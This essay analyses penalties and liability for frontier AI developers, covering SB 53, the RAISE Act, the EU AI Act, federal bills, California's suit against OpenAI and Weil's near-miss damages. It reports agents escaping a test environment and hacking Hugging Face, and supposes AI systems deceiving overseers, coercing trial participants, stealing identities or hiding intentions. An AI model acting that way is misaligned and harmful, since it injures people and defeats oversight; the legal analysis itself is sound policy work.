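California's SB 53 was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its penalties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue of more than $500 million. The text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) lists four violations:

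- failing to publish or submit a required document, such as a safety framework
- making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow the developer's own safety framework.

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

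A developer can commit any of the four violations without causing harm, although harm partly determines which incidents it must report. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided the model's behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

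SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature declared that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it set no penalty for failing to take that care.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

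The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules. The Commission can also fine a provider that supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a formal request to make it safer or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

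### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is the federal bill that comes closest to fining developers for skipping a test. It would forbid developers to release an advanced model without taking part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Another 2025 bill, the AI LEAD Act, would instead let people sue once a defective AI product has harmed them.

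In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

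Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day.

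Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, and developers could challenge a block in federal court.

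House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A comprehensive bill was still waiting in mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

| Law or bill | Conduct penalised | Harm or imminent danger required? | Maximum penalty | Status and enforcement |
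|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Failing to publish or report, making false statements, breaking one's own framework | No, but some incidents are reportable only if they cause injury | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; no known penalty |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | As in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
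| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Failing to document, test, reduce systemic risks or report; misleading or obstructing the Commission | No, except for duties to report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026; none known |
| SB 1047 (California), final text | Failing to take required precautions; releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes, for civil penalties | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | Vetoed in September 2024 |
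| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Releasing an advanced model without taking part in federal testing | No | No upper limit; at least $1 million a day | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Failing to report incidents or catastrophic risks | Not for reports of catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation per day | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |
| Senate draft | Failing to design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Not for blocking a release | None announced | No text published by 14 September 2026 |

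The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as Fortune (2026) reported. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI had placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under its own framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. If a court disagreed and counted the release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $1 million.

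### How lawmakers narrowed two bills

SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions before training a very powerful model. It would also have barred them from using or releasing models that posed "an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harms", in the words of an analysis for the California State Assembly. An earlier draft of the bill, in the legislative database LegiPlex, set civil penalties for breaking these rules, without mentioning harm.

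In August 2024, legislators added a condition that the state could collect a civil penalty from a developer only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop other violations.

This turned an act-based sanction into one that depended mostly on harm. Suppose a developer used $1 billion of computing power to train a model, so that the penalty for a first violation was $100 million. If the state penalised 40% of all violations, the developer would expect to pay $40 million per violation. If only 5% of violations caused harm or imminent danger, and the state penalised only half of those, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million per violation.

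The condition meant a court would have better evidence that the developer's conduct was dangerous, because it would see injuries or an obvious emergency. An injury is evidence about an exposed wire in the same way. But the condition also made the penalty least useful for a disaster that comes without a smaller accident first.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill wasn't "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not ban unreasonable risk. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53.

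New York went through a similar change. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. A developer could be penalised even if no harm occurred, by up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

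The amendments removed the RAISE Act's ban and cut its maximum penalties by 90%. Developers must instead publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer that releases a very dangerous model now breaks the Act only if it also breaks its own framework, misleads people about the risk or fails to meet another duty to publish or report.

### Checking documents and judging danger

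Penalties for failing to publish a framework cost little to enforce and rarely fall on the wrong company, but they are only loosely tied to risk. If one release in ten is dangerous, and developers miss filing deadlines equally often for safe and dangerous releases, nine in ten fines for late filing will be for safe releases.

Disclosure can still make other penalties more effective by making violations easier to detect. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, and from January 2027 the state must publish annual reports with anonymised information about safety incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. If these measures raised the chance of detecting a skipped test from 40% to 60%, the fine needed to offset a $300 million gain from skipping it would fall from $750 million to $500 million.

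Penalising developers that break their own frameworks is more closely tied to risk. The developer usually knows more about its models than the state does, and the state only has to compare what the developer did with what it promised. But the developer chooses what to promise. If one developer promises three tests and runs two, while another promises one test and runs it, the state can fine only the first, even though it did more testing. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little or to use vague language.

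Independent audits could expose a weak framework. An early version of SB 53 required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verification organisation licensed by the federal government. The organisation would have access to unredacted material and would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. People with technical knowledge would make a judgement that a court might struggle with, but they would have a commercial reason to please the developers that hire them.

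A ban on unreasonable risk targets the danger itself. If a developer files every document on time and then releases a model with an expected harm of $1 billion, it may have complied with SB 53, but it would have violated the original RAISE Act.

Enforcing the ban would have required the state to judge the risk, which METR's researchers found difficult even with access to a developer's internal evidence. In the earlier comparison of duties, mistaken fines under such a rule cost careful developers about $330 million per release. With the same 10% error rate and the original RAISE Act's maximum of $10 million for a first violation, they would expect to pay only $1 million, so mistakes would discourage few useful releases. But with a 40% chance of detection, a developer that broke the rule would expect to pay only $4 million, which is too little to deter violations.

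The EU has a way to reduce this problem. The Commission can first demand information and access to a model, and fine a provider that refuses. If it finds a serious risk, it can request specific measures and fine a provider that doesn't take them, so the provider knows what it has to do before it faces that fine. The Commission still has to be right about the risk, and the procedure may be too slow for a model that people have already downloaded.

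### Fixed and turnover-based caps

The example developer gains $300 million by skipping a test, and the authority detects 40% of such violations. SB 53 has no separate penalty for skipping a test, but the state could fine the developer if it had promised the test in its framework. At the $1 million maximum, the developer would expect to pay $400,000, or about 0.13% of its gain. The state would have to count the skipped test as more than 750 violations, each fined at the maximum, to make skipping it unprofitable.

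The same maximum can be large enough for a paperwork offence. If the authority detects 95% of developers that fail to publish a report, a $1 million fine deters any developer that would gain less than $950,000 by not publishing. Preparing the report probably costs less than that, but a developer that publishes an alarming result could lose more than that in business.

The EU's maximum fine rises with the developer's size. The next table shows the highest fine for one violation under each law, and what a developer would pay on average per violation if 40% of violations were detected.

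| Turnover in the previous year | SB 53: highest fine | SB 53: average payment | EU: highest fine | EU: average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $400,000 | $30 million | $12 million |
| $10 billion | $1 million | $400,000 | $300 million | $120 million |
| $25 billion | $1 million | $400,000 | $750 million | $300 million |
| $67 billion | $1 million | $400,000 | about $2 billion | about $800 million |

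The last row uses four times the $16.8 billion of quarterly revenue that Mowshowitz reported for Anthropic. At that turnover, the maximum EU fine would exceed the $300 million gain but fall short of the $2.5 billion needed to match the expected harm. A fine of $2.5 billion would require a turnover of about $83 billion.

The EU cap can be much weaker for a fast-growing company, because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If the company's turnover had tripled to $67 billion in the year since, the highest fine would be about $670 million. The average payment would then be about $270 million, slightly less than the gain.

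A turnover-based cap also doesn't depend on how much a company gains from a particular violation. At Anthropic's operating margin of 11%, a fine of 3% of turnover equals about 14 weeks' profit. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected fine is less than six weeks' profit, so even the maximum fine would not deter a violation worth two months' profit.

The FRONTIER Act caps penalties at $1 million per violation per day. With a 40% chance of detection, one violation would have to last more than 750 days for the expected penalty to exceed the $300 million gain. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets $1 million a day as a minimum, so a court that knew the developer's gain could impose a much larger penalty.

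### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representative Erin Houchin cited such an escape when she and the other sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced the bill that month, according to Jay Obernolte's office. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November.

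The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases with health information. OpenAI had admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

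The known damage is small compared with the harm the state fears. Barmann reports that the complaint raises the possibility of AI agents interfering with power grids, hospitals and banks.

The front page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The Attorney General can seek civil penalties under it without proving that anyone lost money. This claim is therefore act-based, and the alleged acts are testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and misleading the public about it.

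The other law concerns public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the community's rights, such as its right to health or safety. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices are a nuisance because they could put the public and critical infrastructure at risk. This claim relies on a continuing danger, and the attack is evidence of it, but the state isn't asking OpenAI to pay for the damage to Hugging Face.

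So liability depends mostly on the act, but the state began its case only after the act had caused harm. The California Attorney General's Office was investigating by September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). If the state learns about unsafe testing only when it leads to an attack that outsiders notice, d(act) is very low. If one unsafe test in 50 ends that way, the state would penalise at most 2% of unsafe tests, so the fine would have to be at least 50 times the expected harm of each test.

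The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court would need to find 120,000 violations to reach $300 million, which is conceivable only if it counts, for example, each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices, according to Boone. Giving up profits would not be enough to deter a developer that might escape detection. At a 40% detection rate, a developer that gained $300 million would expect to hand back $120 million and keep the rest.

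The 80 losses of control don't allow a precise estimate of the expected harm either. If none of them caused a catastrophe and all were equally dangerous, the chance of a catastrophe each time could still be as high as about 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level. For a catastrophe that did $1 billion of damage, the expected harm of each incident would be between almost nothing and about $37 million.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

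Both sides' behaviour is consistent with the earlier analysis of self-reporting. OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents became an allegation in the complaint, so other developers may conclude it is safer to say little. SB 53's penalty for failing to report is too small to change that. If the chance of detection is 40%, the expected penalty for hiding a reportable incident is $400,000, much less than a developer could lose in a lawsuit like this one. Promising developers lower penalties if they report incidents promptly would do more to encourage reporting.

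### The argument for waiting until harm occurs

Penalising risky acts before they cause harm requires lawmakers to agree about a risk that experts dispute. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues that this disagreement is likely to make regulation either too weak or too strict. Some researchers think advanced AI could soon destroy humanity, while others think such fears are overblown, and the political process tends to amplify their disagreement. Liability avoids the problem because developers pay more if they cause more harm, so nobody has to settle the size of the risk in advance.

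Weil adds that developers are best placed to identify useful precautions, which might include changing a model's design or testing it before using it internally. They have little reason to go beyond a list of required precautions, but strict liability gives them a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Disagreement about how much risk a model adds is a strong objection to a large fine for releasing one that poses an unreasonable risk. If two estimates of the added risk differ tenfold, so do the fines they imply. An authority that chose the wrong figure could block useful models or fail to stop dangerous ones. Under strict liability, a developer would use its own estimate and would pay based on the harm that actually occurred.

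But liability increases with harm only until the developer runs out of assets, which is why it failed to deter the example developer. Weil's argument is therefore most persuasive for harms that developers can pay for. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would be liable only for the damage done, however much worse it could have been.

The objection is also weaker against most current penalties. A court doesn't need to know the chance of a catastrophe to decide whether a developer published its framework, lied about a test or concealed an incident. These disclosure duties also produce some of the evidence that could narrow the disagreement and that victims could use in later lawsuits. Weil himself suggests that federal law could coordinate liability with requirements for safety testing, disclosure and insurance.

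## Making liability for harm reach AI risks that rarely materialise

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to keep liability for harm as the main way of governing AI, but to make developers pay for disasters they risked as well as harm they caused. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he accepts that existing tort law deters very large harms too weakly, because a disaster could bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts, and nobody could then collect damages.

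He would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the actual harm. He still presented the three together in a talk at Harvard (2026).

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and pose a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will probably spread to many developers, and that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to users. A legislature could settle whether the doctrine covers training frontier models.

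Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, takes a narrower approach. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

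### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

Strict liability makes it easier to win a lawsuit, but it doesn't help if the developer can't pay the damages. Weil proposes charging the developer for the risk of such uncollectable damages after a near miss, when the developer can still pay and the way the system failed suggests that the harm could have been much larger.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages, for a total of $2 billion.

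That total is too low unless the near miss was certain to happen. If it had only a 10% chance, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make the average payment equal the expected harm, a court has to divide by the chance of the near miss:

**Near-miss award = uncollectable expected harm / chance of a payable near miss**

The award in the clinical trial should then be $20 billion. This follows from the earlier formula for an act-based sanction, qh/d(act), with the near miss as the event that reveals the act. Harm still triggers the award, but most of the payment is for the risk.

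Weil's own formula gives the same result if courts apply it consistently. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he multiplies the plaintiff's damages by the uncollectable expected harm and divides by the total payable harm that the defendant's conduct was expected to cause. Suppose the uncollectable expected harm is $1 billion, and there is a 1% chance of a near miss that does $50 million of damage. The expected payable harm is then $500,000. A plaintiff who lost $1 million would receive $2 billion, and all the plaintiffs together would receive $100 billion, which is $1 billion divided by 1%. But Weil also suggests estimating the payable harm from what the system actually did. That would replace the $500,000 with $50 million and cut the total award to $1 billion, a hundredth of the right amount.

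The formula's final term weights each accident by how closely it is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the chance of the accident also halve the catastrophic risk, the weight is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, the weight is 0.2. Suppose a system could have one accident of each kind, each with a 1% chance and the same damage, and the uncollectable expected harm is again $1 billion. Without the weights, the award for either accident would be $50 billion. With them, it is about $83 billion for the closely related accident and about $17 billion for the other. The developer still expects to pay $1 billion, but it gains more from preventing the accident that is more closely related to the catastrophe.

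Such awards are hard to obtain under existing law. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200 even before the correction. Weil adds in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that didn't occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Legislatures could also announce the rule before the first accident, which matters because developers respond to the liability they expect.

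### When the award is more than the developer owns

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a near miss for which the developer must pay damages. For the developer to expect to pay $1 billion, the award should be $100 billion. A developer with only $50 billion can pay half of that, so it expects to pay $500 million.

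That is still a large improvement on ordinary liability, under which the developer would pay only after a catastrophe and would expect to lose at most $5 million. Near misses are a hundred times as likely as the catastrophe, so near-miss damages put the developer's assets at risk that much more often. The improvement shrinks as near misses become rarer.

| Chance of a near miss | Award | Expected payment with assets of $50 billion | Expected payment with assets of $131 billion |
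|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2% | $50 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $50 million | $131 million |

The last column uses the amount Anthropic had on hand, according to its IPO filing. Even that wouldn't be enough if the chance of a near miss were 0.1%.

In the earlier example, the developer gained $300 million by skipping a test and expected to pay $125 million in ordinary liability. With assets of $50 billion, it would run the test under near-miss damages if skipping it raised the chance of a near miss by more than 0.35 percentage points.

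Limited assets also give the developer a reason to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Weil worries about this, and his formula guards against it as long as the developer can pay. If the developer makes near misses ten times rarer and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the award becomes ten times larger and the expected payment stays at $1 billion. But a developer with $50 billion can pay no more than that, however large the award. Cutting the chance of a near miss from 1% to 0.1% would reduce its expected payment from $500 million to $50 million, so it would spend up to $450 million to make that cut, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

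Some catastrophes may have no near misses, because a model able to carry out a catastrophic attack might also be able to hide its intentions until then. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said that a capable system might still reveal itself through a failed attempt, or because its goals were limited to a narrow task. He acknowledged that he didn't know how common such warnings would be, and said that dangers unlikely to produce them would require other policies.

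### What compulsory insurance would add

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous models. In one version he described on AXRP, a regulator estimates h, the worst harm that a model could do, and sets the amount of cover. The insurer estimates the chance of a claim, and the developer can release the model once it finds a policy it can afford.

If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion award and put the chance of a near miss at 1%, it would charge about $1 billion plus its costs and profit. The developer would pay this at release, whether or not a near miss followed.

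Insurance also helps when the developer underestimates the danger. A developer that could pay a $100 billion award in full, but put the chance of a near miss at 0.01%, would expect the award to cost it only $10 million. With insurance, it would have to pay the insurer's price regardless of its own estimate. Weil thinks insurers are more cautious than developers because insurers lose money if they underestimate risks.

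This approach is limited by how much cover developers can buy. Weil told AXRP that the largest policies tended to be around $10 billion. His paper used $1 trillion as the boundary between insurable and uninsurable harm, but he suggested that courts start with a low boundary and raise it for developers that show they can buy more cover. With $10 billion of cover and a 1% chance of a claim, the premium would be about $100 million, too little to deter a developer that stands to gain $300 million. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

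If no insurer would sell the $100 billion of cover the regulator demanded, the requirement would ban the release unless investors gave the developer enough capital to insure itself. Weil accepts that consequence. He thinks nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so developers or their insurers should bear the risk of a catastrophe. For the same reason, he rejects a liability cap like the one for American nuclear plants. But he concedes that developers and their insurers could still take too much risk if both were confident that near misses wouldn't happen.

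Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes other AI developers as another source of money. If one firm couldn't pay for all the harm it caused, the others would cover the excess in proportion to how risky they were, judged by measures such as their computing power and AI revenue. If a disaster did $200 billion of harm and the responsible firm had $50 billion, a rival assigned a third of the remaining $150 billion would owe $50 billion. Victims would collect more, and rivals would have a reason to press each other to be careful, but the responsible firm would still lose no more than its own $50 billion.

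More liability can also make insurance wasteful. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would greatly increase duplicated coverage. If it prevented $10 of expected harm per person but added $15 to what each person paid for insurance, directly or through higher prices, the people it was meant to protect would be worse off. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries, which people's own policies may already cover, and weaker for a catastrophe whose losses exceed everyone's insurance.

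### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) adopts Weil's first proposal without the other two. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published it in July 2026 as a model for state legislatures. It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

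- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over twelve months, and property damage also counts over twelve months. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

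If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, for instance because one had fine-tuned another's, victims could collect the whole amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer that let people download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years. The bill exempts independent companies that only use or resell a model, and voids contracts that would make them cover a frontier developer's liability.

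The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's labs. Removing the burden of proving negligence raises d(harm), but in the earlier example even certain liability after a disaster didn't make the developer run the test.

The thresholds limit the bill to large harms. An accident that killed 99 people and did $900 million of damage wouldn't trigger it, unless it also disrupted critical infrastructure or injured enough people. Most of the near misses on which Weil relies wouldn't trigger it either. The bill would work best for disasters costing perhaps $1 billion to $50 billion, which rich developers could pay for. Above that range, victims would have a claim, but developers wouldn't have the money to pay it. Holding several developers liable helps somewhat, but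 Weil estimates that it raises the largest harm they could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

The state's Attorney General could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the violation involved catastrophic harm to infrastructure. The bill leaves other law in place, so victims of smaller accidents could still sue for negligence. A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would hold developers to existing state laws on defective products.

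### Strict liability near insolvency

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability can make developers less careful than negligence does when the stakes are highest. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. If it had assets of $50 billion, it would expect to lose $500 million either way, although its choice raises the expected harm from $10 billion to $50 billion.

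Under negligence, the safer choice might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. If that gave the developer an even chance of escaping liability, the safer choice would save it $250 million on average. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could argue for better testing as protection against insolvency, an argument they would not have under strict liability.

Near-miss damages can restore the difference, but only for a very rich developer. If each release had a 10% chance of a near miss, the awards would be about $100 billion for the safer release and $500 billion for the riskier one. A developer with $900 billion would have good reason to choose the safer release, but one with $50 billion would lose everything after a near miss from either.

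In a more detailed example in a footnote, Ramakrishnan considers a developer with $5 billion that can choose among three safety regimes to reduce the chance of a disaster that would do $200 billion of harm. The table shows what each choice would cost, assuming that a strictly liable developer always has to pay after a disaster.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost to society, including expected harm | Cost to the developer under strict liability |
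|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one.

Now suppose that courts apply negligence and treat the advanced regime as reasonable care. The developer complies, because it can avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million cost of the basic regime. Negligence therefore halves the chance of disaster, which is the advantage that Shavell's model predicted for actors who can't pay for the harm.

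On Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence would not lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive regime, although he writes that it too gives a significant incentive to do so. If courts required the comprehensive regime, complying would cost $200 million, while the basic regime and its expected liability would cost only $60 million. The developer would go back to the basic regime, so the risk would be twice as high as under the more lenient standard.

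Adding an act-based sanction to strict liability can close the gap. The comprehensive regime becomes the developer's cheapest choice if the developer faces an expected fine of more than $145 million for adopting anything less. An authority that detected 40% of violations could achieve this with a fine of about $370 million, which the developer could pay.

Weil's near-miss damages could also work here. Suppose each regime reduces near misses in the same proportion as disasters, and either event would cost the developer everything it has. The developer would then choose the comprehensive regime if near misses were more than 6.5 times as likely as disasters, but the advanced one if they were only five times as likely.

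This example depends on the developer having modest assets. A strictly liable developer with more than $37.5 billion would choose the comprehensive regime without any fine, and $30 billion would be enough under a negligence rule that required that regime. The richest developers have more than that, so Ramakrishnan's objection applies mainly to smaller developers, to much larger disasters, and to precautions that cost far more than $200 million.

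### Whether releasing a model can be negligent

Weil's main argument against negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. He gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have taken a lighter car. He likewise expects courts to ask whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of model at all.

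He repeats the argument in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, an unpublished manuscript from July 2026. As Ramakrishnan quotes it, some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In such cases, a court could not name any reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil is wrong about the law. A court can treat the release itself as the careless act, and courts have done so for other products. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), the British judge Lord Reid wrote that if people couldn't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

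Courts sometimes refuse to consider such claims. Ramakrishnan explains the refusals partly by social norms, which allow a driver to take the scenic route but don't allow a company to release a dangerous AI system whose behaviour is hard to predict. He found no case of an AI developer arguing in its defence that a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers had instead claimed that they took reasonable precautions.

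Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about proving causation. A victim who shows that a developer skipped a test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this will be difficult because models are opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when there is strong evidence of negligence, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos.

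If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence liability can deter a release that does more harm than good. But the court would have to weigh the model's total risk against its total benefit. Strict liability avoids this judgement, which also makes a ban on "unreasonable risk" hard to enforce.

Strict liability, in turn, can discourage releases that would benefit society, because the developer pays for all the harm but doesn't receive all the benefits. Suppose a new capability would earn the developer $100 million, bring other people $500 million in benefits and cause $200 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer that could pay for the harm would withhold the capability, and society would lose a net benefit of $400 million. Under negligence, a court could decide that releasing it was reasonable. A fine equal to the full expected harm would also lead the developer to withhold it.

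Weil would deal with this problem through grants, tax credits and prizes for beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about a particular capability. If a piece of code is usually harmless but occasionally helps a criminal, a strictly liable developer still has reason to stop its model from writing that code, however large the subsidy.

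### Liability for risks that developers discover

Liability can discourage developers from investigating risks, partly because evidence that they knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products are also tempted not to investigate, but regulators often require them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation is stronger for AI developers because they face no comparable requirements.

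Switching to strict liability wouldn't remove the problem. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove which model caused the harm, and evidence of recklessness would still increase the damages. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let people download a model. If criminals used a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, there might be no record linking the attack to the model, whereas the developer could keep logs if the model ran on its own computers. The riskier release might therefore reduce the developer's expected liability. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to consider that a court might find the riskier release careless.

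Weil's near-miss award would partly discourage developers from staying ignorant of risks. He would base it on what a reasonable person would have estimated from the information that the developer "had or reasonably should have had" at the time, so skipping an obvious test wouldn't reduce the award. But a developer might still avoid looking for a danger that no outsider would expect it to know about, because finding it could increase the award. If the available evidence suggested a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and private research showed that the chance was 1 in 1,000, a developer that released the model anyway would face an award ten times as large.

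As with the fines that depended on a test result, the developer would still gain from investigating if good results lowered the award as readily as bad ones raised it. But a jury may be less willing to believe a developer's good results than its bad ones.

### Postponing the argument about the size of the risk

Weil's claim that liability works without prior agreement about the risk is less true of near-miss damages than of ordinary damages. To set the award in the $10 trillion example, a jury would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 implies an award of $100 billion, while 1 in 100,000 implies $10 billion.

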